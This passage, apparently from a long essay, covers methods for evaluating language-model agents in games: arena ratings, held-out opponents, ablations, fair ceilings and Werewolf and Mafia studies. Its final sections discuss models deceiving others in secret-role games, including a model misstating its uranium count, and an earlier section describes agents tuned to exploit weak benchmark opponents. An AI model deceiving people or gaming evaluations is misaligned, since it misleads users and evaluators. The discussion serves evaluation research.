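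A simulation shows that the choice of pairings can have an even larger effect. Plomecka and colleagues removed one model at a time and simulated its return. They drew its results from its own fitted ratings in each game, so its ability stayed the same. The simulated scheduler stopped one-sided pairings after about two games, while the live one had played about seven, so the returning model met more opponents of its own level. The three best models ended between 61 and 71 points below their real ratings. The published 95 per cent intervals are only about 14 points wide, because they cover luck in the games played but not the choice of games. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) also warns that classic rating systems were not designed for data spread unevenly over tasks and agents.

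Ratings from different arenas are even less comparable. GPT-6 Astra is 580 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.4 in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower benchmark and 105 points ahead in Game Arena. The first gap implies that it beats GPT-5.4 97 per cent of the time, and the second 65 per cent. Both may be accurate, because the first comes from a single game of deception and the second is an average over ten games with different opponents.

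### What each kind of opponent allows an evaluator to claim

A designer can choose between several kinds of opponent, and each supports a different claim:

| Opponents | What a score can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed script | How often the agent beats this opponent, on a scale that stays the same for years | Agents can learn the script, and strong ones may all win |
| A frozen pool | Progress against a known range of playing styles | Developers can tune agents to its members |
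| Held-out partners | How well the agent copes with players it has not met | The partners must stay secret, and there may be few of them |
| An open arena | Which agent leads the current field | Ratings depend on who enters and who plays whom |
| Self-play | Whether the roles are balanced, and how well copies cooperate | It can't show whether the agent is better than others |

A frozen pool is a set of players that the designer saves and never changes. It removes the drift that affected GPT-5.5, but it gives developers a fixed target. Suppose a new agent is no better than the ten members of such a pool and would normally win half its games. Its developers notice that three of the members always trust the first player who offers them an alliance. The agent learns to make the offer and betray them, and it now wins 95 per cent of its games against those three. Its average rises to

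0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 63.5 per cent

If the pool's members all have the same fixed rating, this adds 96 Elo points, though the agent's strength against opponents without the weakness is unchanged. A developer who tries many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to select such tricks without noticing. The same effect may partly explain why the StarCraft programs in McPheeters's test did better after more practice against the strongest opponents on the roster.

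An evaluator can detect this by letting the developer practise against one set of players and scoring the agent against another, held-out set. In the example, the agent would score 63.5 per cent against the familiar pool and 50 per cent against new players, and the difference measures how much it gained from the trick. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, places the tested agents among players they did not meet in training. It also covers cooperation, where familiar partners can mislead as much as familiar opponents. The agents in Tessera and colleagues' prediction game, for example, lost about half their points when strangers replaced some of their partners.

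New partners have to behave differently, because a held-out set of 20 thieves that all act like the first one is in effect a single opponent. People can also learn a little about the hidden players from every published score, so the evaluator has to replace those players from time to time, which makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare.

In self-play, copies of one model take every seat. Any model, strong or weak, will then have a win rate of 50 per cent in a symmetrical two-player game. Self-play results are more useful when the roles differ. *Werewolf Arena* used them to check whether the roles were balanced. If werewolves win 70 per cent of self-play games, a model that wins 60 per cent as a werewolf against equal opponents has done badly, even though it won most of its games.

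### Relative scores and real progress

The best argument for an open arena is that it is hard to outgrow. A fixed test stops distinguishing between models once they all pass it, and the strongest models reached the top of ARC-AGI-3 within eight months of its release. Google notes that an arena gets harder as the competition improves, and in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* it commits to continuously adding new models and harnesses. An arena also has no list of answers to leak, and an agent that relies on one trick will lose its advantage once its rivals adapt.

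An arena always has a winner, even if every player in it is bad. In GTO Wizard's poker results of March 2026, all the language models lost heavily to a conventional program after AIVAT was used to correct for luck. A league of only those models would have ranked them without showing how badly they played. If every model in an arena improved by the same amount, the ratings would not change.

Pursuing a higher rating can also lead developers in the wrong direction. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* simulates this pursuit with several independent skills and finds that it can reward narrow specialisation. The four-room illustration suggests why. In a pool with 80 per cent thieves, a 10-point improvement against thieves adds 8 points to the score, while the same improvement against wanderers adds 2. A developer with limited time will work on playing against thieves.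 If others do the same, the arena fills with specialists, and their weakness against wanderers causes no problems until they meet wanderers in real use.

An evaluator can get some of the advantages of both approaches by entering a few fixed players in an open arena. If the newest models beat these players more often than last year's models did, the field has improved, at least against those styles of play. For some games, the fixed player can be perfect. Four in a Row, one of the ten games in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, is a solved game in which the player who moves first can always force a win. A model that moves first against a perfect program should therefore win every game, and its win rate against that program means the same thing whichever other models are in the arena.

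## What a win or a loss shows about the agent

A win rate against a perfect program keeps its meaning from year to year, but it doesn't tell us why the agent lost a particular game. Suppose an agent plays the version of the four-room illustration with the lamp. While it waits in A, the second character comes in and leaves with the lamp. By the time the agent reaches the key's room, the key has gone too, and it loses. At least six explanations fit this result:

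1. The agent never saw the clue, for example because the harness cut the sentence about the lamp from its input.
2. It saw that the lamp had gone but forgot this before it mattered.
3. It remembered the lamp but misjudged the character's goal, taking the thief for a wanderer.
4. It recognised the thief but planned badly, perhaps by waiting another turn in A.
5. It chose the right move but wrote the command in a form that the engine rejected, which cost it a turn.
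6. It played as well as anyone could have, and the thief happened to walk towards the key.

A win is just as ambiguous, because an agent that ignores the lamp will still win many of the games where the character is a wanderer.

An evaluator with good records can answer some of these questions. The engine's log lists rejected commands, and the evaluator can check whether the sentence about the lamp reached the model. The evaluator can assess luck by playing the best policy many times from the same position. Forgetting, misjudgement and bad planning are harder to tell apart because they happen inside the model.

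The cause of a failure is easier to find in agents that produce a separate output at each stage. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method for testing agents that navigate using images and instructions. The method compares the objects the agent detected, its memory of the route and its planned path with reference answers, then checks whether its commands follow its own plan. An agent that correctly follows a bad plan therefore has a planning error but no decision error. Many game-playing models return only a command, so there are no intermediate outputs to check.

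### Giving information back in steps

An evaluator can also treat the model as a black box and supply the missing information one piece at a time. Suppose agent A, which won 60 per cent of its games earlier, does the same in a larger version of the illustration. There are more rooms and more turns, and the agent should hurry if the character is a thief but can search carefully if it is a wanderer. These invented win rates show what the evaluator might find:

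| What agent A receives | Win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal observations | 60% | – |
| Also a full log of what it has seen | 66% | 6 points |
| Also the character's goal | 85% | 19 points |
| Also the contents of every room | 95% | 10 points |

The agent has already seen everything in the log, so the first gain suggests that it forgets things or fails to find them in a long input. The second gain comes from knowing the goal and the third from seeing the hidden rooms. No further information could prevent the remaining 5 per cent of losses, which must come from bad plans, invalid moves or bad luck.

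The model and the rest of the harness have to stay the same throughout, unlike in James's dungeon, where both changed. The evaluator also needs about 1,000 games with the log and 1,000 without it to detect the 6-point gain with 80 per cent power, though shared seeds can reduce the number needed.

The gains also depend on the order in which the evaluator adds the aids. Suppose agent A wins 72 per cent of its games when it knows the goal but has no log. Adding the goal first is then worth 12 points, and adding the log afterwards is worth 13. The two aids now look about equally important, whereas in the table the log seemed to matter much less. Together they add 25 points, but the gains from adding each one alone total only 18. The other 7 points appear only when the agent has both, perhaps because knowing that the character is a thief is more useful to an agent that remembers where it last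 saw the thief. The evaluator can average over the two orders, which gives 9.5 points for the log and 15.5 for the goal, but publishing all four win rates is better because the average hides the interaction.

An aid may also fail to help an agent that needs it. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in the card game Hanabi where the prompt included deductions about the agent's own hidden cards. When the researchers removed these deductions, the average score rose slightly, from 14.5 to 15.4. They concluded that the agents had not used the information effectively. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have decided that the agents could already make the deductions themselves.

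### The fair ceiling

Agent A wins 35 points more when it has all three aids, but not all of that gap is due to poor play, because even an ideal player would lack the hidden facts. Suppose an ideal player, given only A's normal observations, would win 78 per cent of games, 18 points more than A. That figure is the fair ceiling, the same idea as the perfect-memory version of Battleship that Tao and colleagues used. When A knows the goal, it wins 85 per cent, more than the ideal player does without that knowledge. Some of the 19-point gain from telling A the goal must therefore come from information that no player could have inferred in time.

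In secret-role games, even perfect play can have a very low win rate. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) calculates exact results for small versions of Avalon, a game in which a good team tries to succeed despite hidden traitors. In one version, the good team wins only about 28 per cent of the time when both sides play perfectly. A model that won 28 per cent of its games in that version would look weaker than one that won half its games in an easier version.

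Calculating a fair ceiling requires an ideal player, which designers can build if they keep the hidden processes simple. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) does this for a business simulation in which the agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six hidden factors, including demand, port congestion and the state of a canal, move between normal and stressed conditions regardless of what the agent does. The agent sees only noisy symptoms, such as longer waits at the port, and must explain its reasoning with every order.

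The reference player receives the same observations. It updates an exact belief about each factor with Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures, and chooses the cheapest of a short list of actions. At the other extreme, a simple rule ignores the symptoms and always tops up the stock to a fixed level. If C is the total cost, an agent's skill is

skill = (C_rule − C_agent) ÷ (C_rule − C_reference)

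A skill of 0 means the agent did no better than the simple rule, and a skill of 1 means it matched the reference player. On one seed, the rule cost $9,101, the reference player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude's skill was 0.26. Over all the seeds, the models were much more alike in what they noticed than in what they achieved:

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
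| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

Two of the models usually identified the problem but still did worse than a rule that used no observations. Deb and Krishnan found cases of both ordering too little and ordering too much. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but counted the 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind it, as usable stock. It ordered nothing more and ended with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure, then ordered 80 units when 117 were already on the way and customers bought about 20 a week.

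The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they get only a description of each factor in words, while the reference player knows the exact probabilities. Naming a problem is also easier than judging how long it will last. Some actions that look poor may therefore result from inaccurate beliefs that the agent's explanation didn't reveal.

### Beliefs that the agent doesn't use

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues instead that language-model agents lack a compact summary of history, which a belief provides. If so, giving them a good belief should make them play much better, but experiments on models' internals suggest that it may not.

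Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested the openly available models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The games were a form of poker, a secret-role game called The Chameleon, and a game in which the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy. The researchers trained *probes*, simple formulas that predict a hidden fact from the numbers inside the model, and also asked the model for that fact directly. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five tests across the three games.

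The researchers then calculated which action would give the highest payoff if the probe's estimate were correct. In about 95 per cent of the repeated games, that action would have given a higher payoff than the model's own play. But writing the estimate into the prompt changed the model's choices without reliably raising its payoff.

An evaluator can't separate a misjudged goal from a bad plan just by asking the agent what it believes. A probe is trained on the correct answers, so it may extract information that the model holds but never assembles into a belief. The models in these tests were fairly small, and the main prompt for the repeated games told them to answer with a single letter. A current model that reasons before it acts may make better use of what it knows.

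### Supplying beliefs in Werewolf

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a large test of supplied beliefs. The team ran 1,080 nine-player games of Werewolf in which the same DeepSeek model controlled every player. Each game had three werewolves, and the good side had three villagers, a hunter, a seer who could check one player's role each night, and a witch who could save or poison somebody.

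The researchers used code to keep each player's information separate, instead of telling the model to ignore what it shouldn't know. Only the game engine stored the roles. Before each decision, a program collected the facts that the player was allowed to know and passed them on as plain data, with no link back to the engine. The player could still be fooled, but it couldn't look up the roles.

Another program kept a set of beliefs for each player about everyone else's role. It updated them after public claims, votes, deaths and the player's own private discoveries. If b is the probability that somebody has a certain role, then

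logit(new b) = logit(old b) + w × d × c

The *logit* of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p ÷ (1 − p). The weight w depends on the type of event, d on whether the event points towards or away from the role, and c on how far the player trusts the source. The researchers chose these values by hand, so the result only roughly imitates Bayes' rule. The harness put a summary, such as a list of the main suspects, into the player's prompt and described it as a subjective signal.

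For the main comparison, the researchers played 200 seeds twice, once with the summaries and once without. The good side won 20.5 per cent of games without them and 39 per cent with them. The winner changed on 79 seeds, in the good side's favour on 58 and against it on 21. If the summaries made no difference, these seeds should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

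(|58 − 21| − 1)² ÷ (58 + 21) = 16.4

A value this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The witch also became more careful with her poison. Without the summaries, she used it in 29 games and hit a member of her own side in 22. With the summaries, she used it in 11 games and hit her own side in 4.

The obvious explanation is that the good players used the beliefs to find the werewolves, but two other results count against it. Players' actions matched the top suggestion in only about 21 per cent of the relevant decisions. This figure may understate the influence of the beliefs, since a player might use the list to rule somebody out or to speak more cautiously. The researchers also gave the summaries to only one side at a time:

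| Who received beliefs | Games | Good side's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% |
| The good side only | 150 | 25.3% |
| The werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% |
| Everybody | 200 | 39.0% |

The good side gained 10.8 points, or about 2.3 standard errors, when only the werewolves had the beliefs. Better deduction by the good players can't explain that gain. The werewolves already know who the other werewolves are, so a list of suspects should help them little, and the summaries may have made them play worse, for example by distracting them with information they didn't need. The good side also did 6 points better in this setup than when only it had the beliefs, but that gap is just 1.2 standard errors and may be luck.

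Gao and colleagues don't settle why the beliefs raised the win rate, partly because of their baseline. They made it by removing the beliefs from a prompt designed around them, which may have left the players with a worse prompt than one written without beliefs in mind. They propose testing a prompt written without beliefs, and also testing shuffled beliefs, which would look the same but contain no useful information. If shuffled beliefs raised the win rate just as much, the content of the beliefs couldn't be the reason.

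When players were told more forcefully to follow the top suggestion, the share of matching actions rose only from 25 to 28 per cent, in 80 games with each prompt. The good side's win rate fell from 41 to 36 per cent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The suggestions may not have been accurate enough to follow more often. When only the good side had beliefs, the top suspect was a werewolf 49 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for a random guess among the other eight players at the start.

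The researchers also checked whether a busy server could have distorted the results. When a call to the model fails, the harness substitutes a safe action. This could hurt the good side more, because a failed call may waste the witch's power, while werewolves can make up for each other's failed calls. The researchers ran 100 more games with beliefs for everybody and raised the concurrency, the amount of work running at once, from 4 to 32. No calls failed at either level, which rules out failed calls as an explanation for the main result. The good side won 30 per cent of these games, compared with 39 per cent in the main test, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors. There were too few games to show that load has no effect on how the model plays.

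### Illegal actions in a game with fog

Rejected commands can provide more detail about an agent than wins. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a strategy game in which two language models try to destroy each other's base on a 13-by-7 grid covered by fog of war. Each turn, a model can take up to three actions and send its opponent a message. It can win with tanks or with a nuclear bomb, which requires a silo, 25 units of uranium and knowledge of where the enemy base is. Neither player can see the other's uranium.

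By June 2026, 15 models had played 54 matches and attempted 5,258 actions. The engine rejected 295 of these as illegal:

| Reason for rejection | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The cell was outside the player's field of view | 101 | 34% |
| The unit didn't exist or wasn't the player's | 55 | 19% |
| There was no valid enemy target in the cell | 14 | 5% |
| Other errors, such as moving too far or building on an occupied cell | 125 | 42% |

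Ricci groups the first three reasons, which make up about 58 per cent of the total, as failures to keep track of a partly hidden world. He concludes that the rate of illegal actions measures how well a model maintains its beliefs. This is reasonable for an attack on a tank that has already left, but less clear for a cell outside the field of view. Under the rules, if a scout moves away and the player then tries to build where it was looking, the engine rejects the building. A model that makes this mistake may know exactly what is on the map but list its actions in the wrong order.

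Models that took fewer illegal actions didn't clearly win more. The correlation between a model's illegal-action rate and its points per match was −0.35, which could easily be chance with only 15 models. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest rate, 1.1 per cent, but won only two of its five matches, while GPT-5.5 had a rate of 5.6 per cent and won all seven of its matches.

A nuclear launch decided 46 of the 54 matches, and the loser never launched a bomb in any of them. Launches are secret and take effect only at the end of the turn, so the loser had no warning. Ricci therefore attributes the pattern mainly to the rules rather than to the loser's failure to deter the enemy or strike back.

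The evidence is too limited for a firm ranking. Models played between 3 and 15 matches, against different opponents, and the pairs didn't systematically swap sides. Even GPT-5.5's perfect record is compatible with a true win rate of 59 per cent. The matches also span seven versions of the game. In the first 18 matches, a base could survive twice as much damage as in the 36 later ones. All of the first 18 ended with a bomb, compared with 78 per cent of the later matches.

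The prompt was meant to explain only the rules, but during these matches it also advised players to "Scout with a drone early" and to push tanks and a scout into enemy territory. Models built 251 drones and 576 tanks, but we can't tell how much of this was due to the advice. Ricci has since removed the advice but has not repeated the matches without it.

### Varying one difficulty at a time

A model can lose at Age of LLM because of the fog, the opponent or the strict format, and the matches don't show how much each contributes. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (February 2026) describes an attempt to separate such difficulties in a single-player game. The agent has to collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5-by-5 block of cells around it. Some of what it sees is wrong, some cells have no fixed contents until it spends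 resources to examine them, and some tiles follow rules it hasn't been told. Hazards spread, the agent is sometimes teleported, and its movements can become less reliable partway through.

With all these difficulties switched on, five models each played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest win rate on the smallest and largest grids, at 50 and 38 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest on the middle one, at 42 per cent. The researchers think the order changed because different strategies suit different conditions. That may be true, but luck could also have changed the order, since a win rate of 40 per cent over 50 games has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

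The researchers then turned off all the difficulties and varied one at a time. This reverses the approach of giving agent A more and more information, because it starts with an easier game and adds obstacles. Some obstacles seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the engine teleported it every ten steps, and it did better with moderate errors in its observations than with none. The researchers suggest that teleporting let the agent explore for free, but the default map has only one landing point, so every teleport after the first would return the agent to a place it had already seen.

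But each point on these curves comes from only five games. An agent with a constant win rate of 60 per cent would win all five about 8 per cent of the time, and one or none about 9 per cent of the time. Its curve would rise and fall by chance even if the difficulty had no effect. The method also misses difficulties that matter only in combination. For example, errors in what the agent sees may do little harm when it can look again, but much more when the map is also changing.

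### Whether winning shows skill at deception

Secret-role games seem to avoid some of these problems because deception is built into their rules. Kao and Vats (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, write that success in Mafia, another name for Werewolf, depends on deceiving others through conversation. *WOLF* (2025) describes such games as directly testing both deception and its detection, and *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) argues that success requires reasoning about other players' intentions and beliefs. The case for using win rates as a measure then has two premises:

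1. A player needs to deceive others, or reason well about them, to win.
2. If one player wins more often than another, it is because it does this better.

Winning a game of deception doesn't show that an agent lies well if its opponent can't tell lies from truth. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide which of two players was the criminal. It was right 50.6 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed at random. A criminal facing such a judge wins about half its games whatever it says, so the same model can look like a good or a bad liar depending on its opponents.

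The second premise is weaker still, because winning also takes memory, valid commands, competent teammates and luck. In Gao and colleagues' test, the werewolves won almost 80 per cent of the games without beliefs, but the same model played both sides, so this mostly reflects the rules and how badly the good side played. Looking at votes instead of wins doesn't solve the problem, because, as *Beyond Survival* (2025) notes, players may deliberately vote against their real opinion to mislead others.

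The best reply is that a better-designed game can isolate these skills. Costa and Vicente created Mini-Mafia, in which the night always goes the same way. The criminal, called the mafioso, kills one villager, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. Three players are left, and the remaining villager has to decide which of the other two to believe. They talk for two rounds and then vote. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, the researchers propose that

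logit(p) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between the two. If m exceeds d by 1, the mafioso wins 73 per cent of games against a villager with v = 1, but only 50 per cent against one with v = 0, who can't be persuaded either way.

Ten models played 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations of models. The researchers repeatedly estimated the three numbers for each model from four fifths of the combinations and used them to predict the results of the rest. The average squared error was 77 per cent lower than if they had predicted an even contest every time. Three numbers per model could not predict new combinations this well if wins came mostly from accidents of conversation.

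This is strong evidence that the game measures something stable about each model, but the data don't fully support the names given to the three skills. A high v means that the villager responds strongly to whoever argues better, so it is fooled more often when the mafioso argues better than the detective. This means v isn't simply an ability to detect lies. The detective's score also depends on whether it speaks up at all. GPT-5 Mini announced what it knew in the first round in 99.8 per cent of games, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9 per cent. Detectives also did 7 percentage points better when they spoke last, an advantage unrelated to social skill.

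Even a perfect measure of skill at deception wouldn't show whether a model tends to deceive when its role doesn't call for it. *Four Bridges* (2026) therefore treats the propensity to deceive as a separate question and points to experiments in which agents misled each other without being told to. The evidence from Age of LLM is less clear. Ricci searched the messages from the end of each match for threats and boasts and found them in 28 per cent of the losers' messages, which he describes as emergent deception. But winners made them almost as often, in 27 per cent, and a player who can't see the enemy's preparations may boast because it expects to win. In one match, DeepSeek V4 Pro said it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, when it had 24, and its opponent accepted a draw. The message alone doesn't show whether this was a lie or a miscount.

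Some researchers measure the effects of what players say instead of counting wins. Kao and Vats gave transcripts of 35 games played by GPT-4o to a program that tried to identify the mafia. The program did worse on these than on 28 games between people, which suggests that the models hid their roles better, although text written by models may also be harder for the program to tell apart. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which researchers record what observers believe about the accuser and the accused before and after an accusation.

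A shift towards a false belief shows that a message misled somebody. To call it deception, we also need evidence that the speaker knew the truth and intended the effect, such as the private message in Patel's game with the false Investigator.
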